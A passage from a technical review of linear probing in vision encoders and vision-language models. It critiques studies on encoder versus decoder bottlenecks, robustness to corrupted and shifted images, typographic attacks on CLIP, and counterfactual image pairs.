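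Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, complicate the choice between encoder and decoder. They tested how well VLMs identify parts of animals and people, such as a cat's ear, from the patches that cover the part. Their data contained 2,840 such regions in 567 images. In place of a trained probe, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate activation and gives a ranking of all the words in the vocabulary. The score for a part is

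$$r = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{rank of the correct word})}{\log(\text{size of the vocabulary})}$$

and they kept the best score among the patches of a region. The models averaged 0.8 or more. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a score of 0.8 puts the correct word in about eighth place.

They then stopped a part's patches from taking in information from the rest of the image, in the encoder, the decoder or both.

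| Where the part was cut off from its surroundings | Effect on identifying the part |
|---|---|
| Decoder only | Slight drop |
| Encoder and decoder | Large drop |
| Encoder only | Close to normal after the decoder's layers |

Normally, the encoder supplies nearly all the context and the decoder mostly uses what it is given. When the encoder can't supply the context, the decoder can rebuild much of it from the other patches, which the encoder processed as usual. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a decoder can recover a detail missing from the whole encoder output, and the data-processing inequality rules that out. The experiment also measures how identifiable the part is in the activations, and doesn't test whether the written answers would be equally robust.

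The two sides of the dispute are partly discussing different tasks and different senses of failure. For dog breeds and matching points, the encoder output would support far better answers than the models give, so the later stages, or their training, limit performance. A stronger encoder might well help on the odd-object task, where the best direct readout reached only 59.8%, and Fu and colleagues point out that people still beat vision models at judging three-dimensional shape. They also found that one VLM, InternVL, did not perform well on tasks where its encoder's readout was poor. Still, a low encoder score is not enough to blame the encoder, as the spatial and colour results show. To blame it, one would want several strong readouts, each with access to the question, to fail on pictures that people can judge correctly.

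### Comparing probe scores across models

All the comparisons so far are within a single model. Comparing across models would also be useful, to see whether those with better probe scores give better answers. *Cosine Misleads* reports a correlation of 0.98 between the two across five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each version generates extra vectors between reading the image and answering, and the versions differ in how those vectors were trained. The probe predicts the correct answer letter from the activation that produces the answer. The benchmark, V*Bench, has 191 questions about small details in cluttered scenes.

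| Version | Probe accuracy | V*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LVR | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| N-LVR | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| D-LVR | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| P-LVR-2 | 50.2% | 57.1% |
| P-LVR-3 | 48.7% | 57.1% |

Three of the five versions score near 70% on the benchmark, and the other two score exactly 57.1%. The correlation is only 0.01 among the upper three, and the lower two don't differ in accuracy, so the 0.98 comes almost entirely from the gap between the two groups. Any other quantity that separates the same two versions from the other three would also correlate strongly with accuracy. The paper's correlation of −0.94 for cosine similarity, which measures how closely the extra vectors match their training targets, comes from the same gap.

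*Cosine Misleads* calls the result descriptive and includes several checks. The correlation stays at 0.97 or higher when any one version is left out, but both groups are still present each time. The 95% interval, 0.69 to 0.99, comes from simulating new benchmark results for the same five versions, so it doesn't reflect how the correlation might change with five different ones.

Agreement is also likely here for a reason that has little to do with probing as a general method. The probe reads the same activation from which the model's output layer computes its answer, and both the probe and the output layer are linear. The paper argues that general competence can't be the whole explanation, because probes at an earlier position had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. But those earlier probes scored between 32.5% and 41.9%, close to the 37.2% from always choosing the most common letter,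 so they had extracted little information that could correlate with accuracy.

The five versions show that this probe can distinguish two clearly weaker models from three stronger ones, but they don't support using it to choose among models of similar quality. N-LVR has the best benchmark score of the five, though its probe score is three points below LVR's.

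## Probes tested on corrupted and shifted images

The comparisons so far used ordinary images. On corrupted or unfamiliar images, a probe can fail either because the representation no longer contains the information or because the probe no longer reads it correctly. A 2021 experiment showed that probe results depend heavily on how the probe reads the representation.

### One encoder, two classifiers

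When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, its developers classified images with the same encoder in two ways. The first was CLIP's usual method of picking the class whose caption best matches the picture. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, write this method as a linear classifier. If $f(x)$ is the image's vector and $w_k$ is the vector of the caption for class $k$, scaled to length one, the score of class $k$ is

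$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{\tau}\, w_k \cdot \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Dividing by the length of $f(x)$ changes all the scores by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which class wins. The captions simply supply the weights of a linear classifier. The second method was a logistic regression on the frozen encoder, which learned its weights from ImageNet's labelled training photographs.

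| Test images | Weights from captions | Weights from ImageNet photographs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs collected in the same way | 70.1% | 75.9% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong | 77.2% | 75.3% | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 60.2% | 57.4% | −2.8 |
| ObjectNet, objects in unusual positions and places | 70.0% | 66.2% | −3.8 |
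| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 88.9% | 84.2% | −4.7 |

(The test sets cover different numbers of categories, so the rows are not comparable with one another.)

The logistic regression gained 9.2 points on ImageNet but lost an average of 1.5 points on the five shifted sets. It improved on only one of them, ImageNetV2, whose makers closely followed ImageNet's procedure. The encoder was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the classifier's weights, and it makes little sense to call an encoder robust without saying which classifier was used with it.

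Effective robustness is a measure of how much better a model does under shift than its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. Taori and colleagues proposed it in 2020 after finding that, for ImageNet models, accuracy under shift rises predictably with accuracy on ImageNet. If $a$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $a'$ its accuracy on shifted images, one fits a line to a group of standard models,

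$$\mathrm{logit}(a') \approx \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{logit}(a), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(a) = \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

and defines effective robustness as the model's actual accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that standard models with 76% on ImageNet score 50% under shift and those with 85% score 62%. A classifier with 76% and 73% then has an effective robustness of 23 points. If training raises its ImageNet accuracy to 85% and its shifted accuracy slips to 72%, its effective robustness falls to 10 points, although it has lost only one point on the shifted images.

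CLIP's developers fitted logistic regressions to 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 labelled photographs per class, and effective robustness shrank as the number of photographs grew. With the full training set, most of CLIP's robustness advantage over standard models was gone. The developers asked whether the regression had learned correlations specific to ImageNet, but said they had no confident answer.

The measure also depends on the reference data. Crabbé and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues that used YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned photographs, as a source distribution in addition to ImageNet, and found that no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. ImageNet-A has a related problem. Its makers selected photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, which partly explains why similar classifiers do badly on it and makes other models look robust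 in comparison.

Crabbé and colleagues also report a simpler measure of robustness to shifts away from ImageNet, the share of ImageNet accuracy that a model retains on the shifted sets. The models ranked in the same order on both measures. CLIP models with the weights learned from captions were the most robust, followed by the same models after further training on ImageNet, and then by models trained only on ImageNet, which typically lost more than half their accuracy. CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not robust either, so learning from captions is not enough to make a model robust.

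They then searched the encoders for signs of robustness. The robust CLIP models represented many distinct concepts, but so did the non-robust ones trained on captioned ImageNet pictures. Being able to decode many concepts from a model is therefore poor evidence that it will handle unfamiliar images well. In their sample, a better sign was a few coordinates with far larger activations than the rest, which they found only in robust models.

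### Refitting the last layer

If new weights can make a robust encoder less robust, better weights might also fix a failing classifier. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on classifiers that had learned to rely on a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of the training pictures show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. In CelebA, a set of portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the pictures show blond men.

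They trained a network in the usual way, froze everything except its last layer, and replaced that layer with a logistic regression. They fitted the regression to a small, separate set of images in which every combination of label and correlate was equally common. In this report's terms, the new last layer is a refitted probe.

| Dataset | Worst group, original layer | Worst group, refitted layer | Average, original layer | Average, refitted layer |
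|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The worst group is the combination of label and correlate with the lowest accuracy. Its accuracy rose by 41 points on CelebA, so the frozen network had represented hair colour much better than its answers reflected. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both datasets. The average weights each group by its frequency in the training data, where relying on the correlate improves accuracy.

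The network for Waterbirds had already trained on ImageNet, where it may have learned about birds. To rule out such help, Kirichenko and colleagues trained another network from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or dress in the bottom half. In training, the digit always matched the garment. On test pictures where the two conflicted, the network relied on the digit, and its accuracy on the garment was 0% in the worst group. A logistic regression on its last convolutional features, fitted to balanced pictures, still recovered the garment with high accuracy. When cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart, replaced the garments, the method recovered the object well at correlations of 95% and 99% but not when the correlation was perfect.

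Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, found much the same for changes in the style or source of images. They trained a network on all but one of several domains, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression to images from every domain, including the held-out one. They then tested the regression on other images from the held-out domain. They call this "cheating" because a real system would not have labels from that domain. Accuracy was 10% to 15% higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same access to the held-out domain, though on a few domains it was about 5% lower.

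Rosenfeld and colleagues also considered whether the representation was so large that a linear classifier could learn anything from it. They repeated the cheating step on a network that had not yet been trained on the task, and the resulting classifier did not reliably perform well. Training on the other domains had therefore made the categories easier for a linear classifier to distinguish in the new domain too.

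Both studies show why a probe trained on clean images can fail without this being strong evidence that information has been lost. But they concern shifts that leave the object clearly visible, and refitting has helped less with corruptions. Kirichenko and colleagues took an ImageNet classifier with 39.8% accuracy on corrupted photographs and refitted its last layer on ordinary pictures and stylised ones without natural textures. Accuracy on the corrupted photographs rose to 40.7%, compared with 45.7% for a network trained throughout on the same pictures. Neither version was trained on the corruptions themselves, so the results don't show how much a probe refitted on corrupted photographs would recover.

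Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried to improve the linear classifier without labels from the new domain. Their method subtracts each training domain's average activation and rescales the activations so that the domains line up. For a new domain, it uses the average of the training domains' rescaling. They found that estimating the new domain's average activation the same way made accuracy much worse, because the averages differ a good deal between domains. They therefore required the classifier to give every class the same probability at each training domain's average, so that it wouldn't need the new domain's average. A shift in the average also made the clean-trained probe fail in the invented fog example.

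### Noise, blur and snow in vision-language models

Chandhok and colleagues, whose probes on clean images featured in the previous section, also measured how corruption affects each stage of a VLM. They added seven corruptions to photographs of 15 kinds of object: four types of noise, two types of blur, and snow. These are the averages for LLaVA-NEXT, with three ways of expressing the loss:

| Stage | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Share retained | Errors multiplied by |
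|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder probe | 97.3% | 89.7% | 7.6 | 92.2% | 3.8 |
| Projector probe | 96.6% | 88.2% | 8.4 | 91.3% | 3.5 |
| Decoder probe | 94.1% | 87.3% | 6.8 | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| Written answer | 94.1% | 87.3% | 6.8 | 92.8% | 2.2 |

Chandhok and colleagues measure robustness by the points of accuracy lost and conclude that the response stage is the most robust and the projector the least. The share of accuracy retained gives the same order. The encoder ranks worst on relative growth in errors because it made so few errors to begin with. Accuracy on the corrupted images matters most to a user, and on that measure the encoder probe ranks first and the written answer last.

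The encoder probe was more accurate than the written answer under all seven corruptions, so the answer's smaller loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the decoder repaired any of the damage. The gap narrowed from 3.2 points on clean images to 2.4 on corrupted ones. One likely reason is that corruption mostly affects images that were already difficult. The model may have answered some of these wrongly even when they were clean, in which case they couldn't add to its loss. One could check this by taking the images each stage got right when clean and counting how many it got wrong when corrupted.

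The problem is most obvious for models with poor answers:

| Model | Encoder probe, clean | Encoder probe, corrupted | Answer, clean | Answer, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% | 90.8% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0% | 95.3% | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% | 95.2% | 38.0% | 38.2% |

BLIP-2's answers appear unaffected by corruption, but their accuracy was only 38.0% on clean images, so even a proportional loss would be small. The encoder probe's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 95.2% under corruption. If BLIP-2 turns the same share of recognised objects into correct answers whether or not the image is corrupted, its answer accuracy should fall from 38.0% to 36.9%. That loss of about one point is easy to miss, especially since the average hides larger changes in both directions. Answer accuracy fell to 34.5% with uniform noise and rose to 40.0% with snow. Chandhok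 and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the response stage only appears robust because visual information already reaches it poorly.

Their conclusion about the projector is less secure. They describe the projectors of the BLIP models as more robust than those of the LLaVA models, which is true when measured by points lost. But the error rate at BLIP-2's projector rose from 1.0% to 4.6%, the largest proportional increase at any stage of the four models. LLaVA-NEXT's projector lost only 0.8 points more than its encoder on a test set of 2,100 images, which is too small a difference to establish a weakness in the projector without an analysis of the paired results.

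A more serious problem is that Chandhok and colleagues don't state whether they trained the probes only on clean images or refitted them on corrupted ones. They say they trained the probes on the training split, tested them on the validation or test split, and added corruptions to the dataset, which fits either procedure. If the probes saw only clean images in training, some of the encoder's 7.6-point loss could come from a mismatch between the probe and the corrupted activations, which refitting would recover. If the probes were trained on corrupted images, the encoder's loss remained despite refitting, while LLaVA-NEXT's answers lost less without any. BLIP-2's decoder probe improved from 57.6% on clean images to 65.0% with snow and 65.5% with defocus blur, which hints at refitting because such a gain would be odd for a probe trained only on clean images. An unstable probe could also produce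 this jump.

### Changed backgrounds

The same uncertainty matters even more in their experiments with backgrounds, for which they used photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The results for InstructBLIP show the probe and the answers reacting quite differently:

| Change to the image | Projector probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| Black background | 90.7% | 61.0% |
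| White background | 89.2% | 56.1% |
| Blurred background | 92.0% | 64.2% |
| Object blacked out to a silhouette, background kept | 69.4% | 41.7% |
| Silhouette on white | 46.9% | 19.4% |
| Edges only | 68.4% | 50.1% |
| Image cut into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled | 75.1% | 53.0% |

A white background raised the probe's accuracy by 10.7 points but lowered the accuracy of the answers by 3.9. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the probe's gain to the removal of distracting objects. Everyday scenes often contain several objects, but the label names only one. Removing the background shows which object is meant, so the probe's accuracy can rise even if the encoder recognises each object no better.

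Kirichenko and colleagues ran a similar test in which the training images are known. They fitted a last layer to ordinary photographs and tested it on the same kinds of object with altered backgrounds. It scored 92% with black backgrounds and 86% with backgrounds from random other pictures, so a misleading background did more harm than a missing one. Refitting the layer on pictures with random backgrounds improved its scores on both sets and on objects pasted onto paintings.

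In the silhouette experiment, a probe score of 69.4% would support different conclusions depending on whether the probe was trained on clean images or refitted on silhouettes. A clean-trained probe with that score would already have been using the outline or the background. A refitted probe could have learned from the silhouettes that one on a road is often a car. Its score would then show that scenes predict objects in COCO, but not that the model uses this relationship. InstructBLIP's written answers avoid this problem because they involve no probe. Their score fell from 41.7% to 19.4% when the background behind the silhouette was removed, which is good evidence that the model uses the background when it can't see the object's details.

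Chandhok and colleagues also infer that VLMs rely more on texture than on shape, since accuracy fell further with edge maps than with shuffled pieces. The comparison is uneven because an edge map removes colour, texture and background at once and looks unlike most photographs. A piece from a 4 × 4 grid is large enough to show a whole wheel or a dog's face, so it preserves a good deal of shape.

### Which layer holds up best

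All of these probes read the output of a whole component, but an earlier layer may work better under shift. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) probed every layer of an 86-million-parameter vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. Their eleven datasets included CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, and five versions of it corrupted at the highest severity. They refitted the probes for each dataset.

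As the datasets became less like the encoder's training data, the last layers fell behind the middle ones. Odonnat and colleagues also probed inside each layer. A transformer layer contains a small network that widens each vector, here from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function, and narrows it again. The widened vector gave the best results on every corrupted set. The figures below are for the best layer in each case:

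| Images | Output of the layer | Widened vector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Low contrast | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| Snow | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Motion blur | 67.8% | 71.2% |
| Speckle noise | 59.8% | 63.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 58.2% | 61.9% |

The fall from 92.1% to 58.2% reflects smaller training sets as well as lost information. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but each corrupted version has 10,000 images in total. With 80% of those used for training, the probes for corrupted images had 8,000 training images, less than a sixth as many as the clean probe. Fitting the clean probe to 8,000 images as well could separate the two effects.

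Odonnat and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is the main reason the last layers do worse. They support this by training the whole encoder on each dataset, after which the last layer was always the best. But this training both makes the images familiar and directly teaches the last layer to separate the categories on which the probe is tested. The second effect alone might well explain the result. They also had no direct measure of shift and ordered the datasets by how accurate the encoder became after training on them, so the ordering could partly reflect how difficult each dataset is.

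A larger study from November, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), covered 15 vision encoders, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on 18 datasets. Across all 270 encoder-dataset combinations, the best place to probe was most often in the last layer, though usually at the widened vector rather than the output. The advice to prefer middle layers under shift is therefore less general than the first study suggested.

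Odonnat and colleagues also fitted probes to clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them unchanged to five corruptions at three severities. With these probes too, the best depth moved towards earlier layers as the corruption became more severe, and the advantage of the best location over the last layer's output grew.

An engineer can't exploit all of that advantage, because the researchers chose the best location by its accuracy on the test images. Choosing a layer by its accuracy on clean images could favour a late layer that loses more accuracy under corruption. Odonnat and colleagues recommend always using the widened vector in the last layer, which beat that layer's output in 63.7% of the 270 combinations. This rule helped on most datasets of drawings and unusual photographs, but barely helped on corrupted images, where the average gain was 0.2 points across four encoders of equal size and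 three corrupted versions of CIFAR-10.

The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of layer. On images with speckle noise, a probe on the last layer's output scored 74.5% with an encoder trained on labelled photographs and 88.4% with DINOv3, an encoder of the same size trained on far more images without labels. The noisy images must still contain enough information to identify most of the objects, so damage to the images alone can't explain a weaker encoder's poor results.

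### A misleading word on the picture

Some shifts add information instead of removing it. In a typographic attack, someone writes the name of a different object on a picture, and CLIP often classifies the picture by the word. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, by placing a wrong category's name at a random position on each photograph. The smallest of the five CLIP models tested classified 74.4% of the original photographs correctly, but 46.9% of those with a wrong name added.

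At every layer, one probe was trained to predict the word and another to predict the object, both from the class token, an extra vector that collects information from the whole image. The word was hard to decode in the early layers and much easier in the second half of the network. At the last layer, the word probe's accuracy was above 99% for every model. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer.

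The representation may still have encoded the object despite the 99% result. A vector with hundreds of coordinates can easily encode both the object and the word, and the object probe's steady improvement suggests that this one did. These probes were also trained on pictures with misleading words, so the object probe could learn to ignore the word, whereas CLIP's caption weights had no such training. An object probe trained only on clean images would have shown whether an ordinary linear classifier makes the same errors, and comparing it with the refitted probe would have shown how much of the accuracy loss came from the readout.

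Within each layer, object and word accuracy tended to rise after the attention step and fall after the small network that follows it. Hufe and colleagues suggest that this network compresses or removes information. The probe results alone can't show whether the information was removed or changed into a form that is harder to read linearly. The previous section described the same problem for the encoders of Molmo and mPLUG-Owl.

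They also trained a linear probe to distinguish pictures with added words from the original photographs. Its area under the ROC curve was 1.0, meaning that it scored every picture with an added word above every original. However, some of the originals already contained writing, such as watermarks, and the probe still classified many of them as free of text. It had learned to recognise the way the researchers added words rather than writing in general, and testing it on held-out pictures made by the same procedure could not have exposed this mistake. A simpler signal, the amount of attention from one part of the model to the image patches, had a lower area of 0.887 but did respond to the writing already in the originals.

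### Object positions in altered robot scenes

Few studies run both a clean-trained and a refitted probe on the same shifted images. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) did so in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* for Pi0, a vision-language-action model, which is a VLM with an added part that produces robot movements. They trained it on ten simulated tasks in turn, such as moving a bowl to a plate, and mixed in stored examples of earlier tasks. They then tested it in the original scenes and with changes to the lighting, background, camera, object layout, image noise, robot's starting position or wording of the instruction.

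In one set of tasks, Pi0 succeeded in 79% of attempts in the original scenes and 52% in the altered scenes just after learning a task. As it learned further tasks, practising the earlier ones with stored examples largely preserved its success on them in the original scenes, where it fell by an average of about 3 percentage points, but not in the altered scenes, where it fell by about 40.

To find out whether the altered scenes had become unreadable, Ruiz and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two positions in space, that of the robot's gripper and that of the object to be moved. The object's position is the better test of vision, because Pi0 receives data about the robot's own joints and doesn't need the image to locate the gripper. They scored the probes with

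$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \hat{z}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert^2}$$

where $z_i$ is the true position, $\hat{z}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{z}$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

Ruiz and colleagues compared three probes. The original probe was trained and tested on the original scenes, the transferred probe was trained on the original scenes and tested on the altered ones, and the refitted probe was trained and tested on the altered scenes. The transferred probe scored worst in 96.6% of comparisons for the gripper and 92.9% for the object. For the object, its median score was about −1.32 on the VLM's activations and −3.33 on those of the part that produces movements. The refitted probe did better than the transferred probe in most cases, but usually worse than the original probe.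 Ruiz and colleagues conclude that much of the information survived, but no longer in a form that a probe trained on the original scenes could read.

Even scores this negative can come from a constant offset in the predictions. If a transferred probe follows the object perfectly except that every prediction is shifted by the same amount, equal to $c$ standard deviations of the true position, its score is $1 - c^2$. A score of −1.32 needs an offset of only about 1.5 standard deviations, and −3.33 needs about 2.1. Subtracting the average error before scoring, or reporting the correlation between true and predicted positions, would show how much of the failure comes from such an offset.

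The probe's design may have made the transfer look worse. Ruiz and colleagues used ordinary least squares, which does not penalise large weights, so the probe can put them on coordinates that barely vary in the original scenes. If those coordinates change in the altered scenes, the predictions can be far off. The score also divides the error by the variation in the true position, so the same error counts for more when the object hardly moves, as in a failed attempt to pick it up. Repeating the comparison with a regularised probe would test the first explanation.

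The results come from one model and one training run, and Ruiz and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. The altered scenes probably didn't wipe out all position information, because the refitted probe could still recover much of it. But the probe results can't establish that Pi0 failed for the same reason as the transferred probe. Pi0's later layers might tolerate such an offset, or they might fail because of a change that the probe doesn't detect.

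## Probes on image pairs that differ in one respect

The shifts in the previous section changed many features of an image at once, and a probe could respond to any of them. In a stricter design, the researcher makes two versions of the same picture that differ in only one feature, such as whether a pedestrian is present, and trains a probe to tell them apart.

Features that are the same in both versions, such as the street, the weather and the camera, then can't predict the label. A rule that uses only those features must give both versions the same answer, so it is right on exactly one of the two and scores exactly 50%, however complex it is. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the difference between its outputs for the two versions is

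$$w\cdot h_{+} - w\cdot h_{-} = w\cdot(h_{+}-h_{-})$$

so anything that adds the same amount to both activations cancels out. A researcher can therefore also score a probe by how often it gives the higher output to the right member of a pair.

Pairs would have helped in the invented example from the theory section, where a probe learned $4o+3s$ because the difficult pedestrians all appeared in the city. Suppose the training set contains the distant pedestrian in the city, the near pedestrian in the countryside, and the same two scenes without the pedestrians. The four points $(o,s)$ are then (1, 2), (4, −2), (−4, 2) and (−4, −2). The max-margin boundary is now $o=-1.5$, which gives the background no weight. But this probe still classifies a roadside post, with $o=-1$, as a pedestrian, because the training pairs contrasted pedestrians only with empty roads.

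### What a pair can still give away

Photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one respect. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) approximates such pairs by matching images with different labels to minimize the total distance between their embeddings, but a handwritten 2 and the 3 it is paired with may still differ in slant or stroke width. Most researchers therefore edit photographs or render scenes. *CounterCount* (2026), for example, changes the number of ears, legs or wheels and has people check each pair.

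*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that standard diffusion inpainting, which fills a masked area with generated content, slightly changes the whole image because the generator encodes and decodes all of it. If only one image in each pair has been inpainted, a probe can learn to detect signs of inpainting instead of the intended difference. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask removes the changes there, but the generated patch may still be detectable.

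Frozen encoders respond to local edits. *Frozen DINO Localizes Image Edits Without a Localizer* (2026) compares an encoder's patch vectors for an image and a slightly perturbed copy, and locates blended-in regions with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.855, even when no generator made them. A probe on averaged patches may do worse. In *Simplicity Prevails* (2026), linear probes that detect fully generated images well were right on at most about 62% of local edits. The paper attributes this to pooling, because the unaltered regions outweigh the edited one. A probe trained on edited pairs might do better.

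Linear probes can easily detect even ordinary image processing. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on 47 frozen encoders to predict how an image had been processed. For some encoders trained on images and captions, the classifiers were more than 80% accurate at distinguishing six levels of JPEG compression, three of sharpening and three of resizing. A probe could therefore predict the label from traces of processing if only the edited image in each pair was saved a second time.

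These traces can also affect what an encoder learns about objects. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which the compression setting was correlated with the object category to varying degrees. The stronger the correlation, the better a linear classifier could predict the setting from the network's activations. When the correlation was strong, the network also recognised objects less well in ordinary test images. Producing both images in a pair by the same procedure, with the same number of edits and the same file settings, removes most of the risk that such traces distinguish them.

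### Why both members must stay in the same fold

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests a probe on each fold after training it on the others. If the two images in a pair are in different folds, the probe is tested on one after training on the other, which is nearly identical but has the opposite label. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image would then be wrong every time. Matched pairs can therefore push a score below chance, whereas near-duplicates with the same label, like the earlier two photographs of one street, inflate it.

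Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) describe the same mechanism in brain imaging in *The Same Analysis Approach*. In their example, a scanner records two conditions in each of four runs. The measurement is 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. Each condition comes first in two of the runs, so a standard t-test correctly finds no difference. But when a classifier trains on three runs and predicts the fourth, the order is no longer balanced in the training data. Two of the three training runs have the opposite order to the test run, so the classifier gets every test trial wrong. The same imbalance arises for a scene when one member of its pair is held out.

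Chance-corrected accuracy would hide such a fault because negative values are set to zero. Görgen and colleagues recommend also running the complete analysis on design variables, such as trial order. For image pairs, one could train the probe on only the position of the edited object and measure how well it performs.

### One concept at a time in street scenes

Theodoridis and colleagues rendered images in the CARLA simulator instead of editing existing ones. They made two sets for each of four concepts: presence, count, spatial relation and orientation. Each set shows the same scenes with one thing changed, and has 500 images per class at each distance. They probed every layer of six small VLMs, two of which are the same model at different stages of training.

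Presence was the easiest concept to detect. By the middle or late encoder layers, probes detected pedestrians and traffic barrels almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but less well at 30 metres and beyond. At 30 metres, a pedestrian's bounding box is 49 by 92 pixels, about 0.2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, so the two images in each pair differ very little. Counting accuracy improved in the decoder. For pedestrians at 10 metres, the chance-corrected accuracy for Ovis2.5 rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to 87.8% at layer 16.

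One of the spatial tasks was to identify which of a truck's two blinkers was on. Probes on averaged patches were close to chance throughout the encoder. In the middle of the decoder, their chance-corrected accuracy at short distances jumped from about 10% to about 90% within one or two layers. But probes given separate averages for the left and right of the picture reached about 85% on Ovis2.5's encoder at 5 metres. The encoder had kept the information in the arrangement of the patches, and the decoder either turned it into a form that survives averaging or moved it to the last token.

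These are some of the results for InternVL3.5 at the shortest distance:

| Question | Encoder probe, averaged patches | Last-token probe, final layer | Written answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 98.1% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 50% |
| How many barrels? | 73.8% | 96.1% | 74.2% | 20% |
| Which blinker is on? | 53.9% | 99.9% | 50.0% | 50% |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 72.6% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 50% |
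| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 56.2% | 63.0% | 53.0% | 50% |
| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 70.1% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 50% |

Theodoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer a perceptual failure if the property is not linearly encoded at the model's last layer, and a cognitive failure if it is. The blinkers are the clearest case of a cognitive failure, because the last token's activation separates the two versions almost perfectly but the model's answers are no better than guessing.

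The output layer is also a linear map from that activation, so the model's answer and the probe differ only in their weights. InternVL3.5 would get an accuracy of exactly 50.0% if it named the same side every time. Even then, its scores for "left" and "right" might move in the correct direction when the blinker changes, but not enough to change which is higher. Comparing those scores within each pair would show whether the output layer fails to use the information or uses it but is too biased towards one side for the answer to change.

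Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that tokens with similar meanings may take probability away from the correct answer. They fitted a sparse classifier to the models' scores for about 150,000 tokens. In several cases, the classifier nearly closed the gap by using variants of the answer words. For InternVL3.5 and the blinkers, the classifier helped only slightly, and the tokens it used were unrelated to left or right.

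One of the models, VST, answered correctly about the blinkers 58% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 81% after further reinforcement learning, while probe accuracy rose only from 98.1% to 99.7%. Much of this "cognitive failure" therefore occurred because the model had not yet learned to report the information, as with the emotion answers that improved so much after Billa's fine-tuning.

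The term "perceptual failure" can also be misleading. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest a better vision encoder as a possible remedy for it. But at 5 metres, probes could decode a pedestrian's walking direction to some extent from Ovis2.5's encoder, using the left and right averages, while probes on the last token reached only 64.9%. This is a perceptual failure by definition, yet Theodoridis and colleagues identify the language decoder as the main bottleneck for orientation at short distances.

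To check that the probes had learned the concepts, their weights were compared. The weights for pedestrians and barrels were more alike than those for unrelated concepts, although the similarity was much lower in InternVL3.5 than in the other models. This result is consistent with a general representation of presence, but also with the roadside-post problem, in which a probe responds to anything extra on the road. Testing the pedestrian probe on barrels would show whether it detects pedestrians specifically or any object.

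They also applied the probes unchanged to real photographs with pedestrians about 5 metres away. Accuracy ranged from 81.5% to 97.6% for presence (168 photographs) and from 61.5% to 90.4% for counting (52 photographs). This is good evidence that the presence probes don't depend on the simulator's graphics. They didn't test spatial relations or orientation this way because they lacked either suitable real images or a good probe.

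### Moving a worker away from an excavator

The two images in a pair can also contain the same objects in different arrangements. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) uses such pairs to study why VLMs raise false alarms about excavators striking construction workers. The model may miss the worker or the excavator, it may fail to encode the distance between them, or it may encode the distance but still answer based on a learned association between danger and workers appearing with excavators.

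Zhou took photographs of building sites, removed every worker by inpainting, and pasted the same cut-out worker into the cleaned scene twice, once near the excavator and once far away. The distance is

$$d = \frac{\lVert c_w - c_e \rVert}{\sqrt{A_e}}$$

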